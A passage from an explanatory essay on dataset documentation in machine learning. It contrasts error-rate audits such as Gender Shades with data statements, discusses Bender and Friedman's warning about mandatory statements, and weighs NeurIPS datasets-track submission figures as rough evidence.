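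An error rate is much closer to a fairness outcome than a data statement is. An audit measures how often the software fails, so readers don't have to infer the effect of a shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data. Error rates also make companies easy to compare, and newspapers can print them. But an error rate doesn't explain the failures. The cause might be the training data, the labels or the design of the model, and a developer would need documentation to narrow it down. An error rate also applies only to the task and people tested, so software that does well on formal portraits of politicians may still fail on security footage.

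The audit still relied partly on dataset documentation. Buolamwini and Gebru could calculate separate error rates only because they had labelled every photograph by skin type and gender, and most face datasets at the time lacked such labels. This documentation covered the test data, while the companies' training data stayed secret throughout.

### The 2018 warning about mandates

Bender and Friedman wanted publishers to eventually require short data statements, but they also imagined how this could go wrong. In their scenario, the Association for Computational Linguistics proposes compulsory data statements in 2026 and adopts a strict standard in 2028. The number of papers from under-represented regions then falls abruptly, because the organisers reject them without review for missing or inadequate statements. New datasets also become rarer, because researchers find it easier to reuse an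 old dataset and copy its statement than to create a new one and write their own.

Nobody can test the scenario directly, because the language conferences have not made full data statements compulsory. Their checklist is much less strict, since authors can answer "no". The study of reporting on annotators recorded what papers said but not where their authors worked, so it can't show whether the checklist excluded anyone.

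Submissions to the NeurIPS datasets track provide a rough check on the second part of the warning. They rose by roughly 10%, from about 1,800 in 2024 to about 2,000 in 2025, when NeurIPS introduced the Croissant requirement. Submissions to the main conference rose by nearly 40% over the same period, and the datasets track had grown by more than 80% the year before. The slowdown is consistent with the warning, but submissions did not fall, and a young track that had grown so fast could equally have slowed without the requirement. The totals also don't show which countries the papers came from.

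A better test would compare submissions and early rejections by region before and after a new rule. Conferences already have this information. They could also apply the rule to a randomly chosen half of submissions, as *PLOS ONE* did.

Copying is harder to judge, because a copied data statement may be accurate if the dataset hasn't changed. Bender and Friedman worried that people would avoid making new datasets. They also wanted researchers to consider the data afresh for each use, which someone who pastes in an old summary may not do. A related weakness of OpenAI's single summary for all its systems is that readers can't tell which data went into which system, though the summary may be true of the company's data as a whole.

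Bender and Friedman proposed to avoid these harms by waiting until data statements were common before standardising them, and by setting up mentoring in advance. Their proposed exemption from page limits would require almost no work from a conference, but mentoring needs experienced volunteers. Without mentoring, a strict rule would be hardest on a small team documenting a language for the first time. Such a team may have nobody who has written a data statement before, and its dataset may be the one the field most needs.
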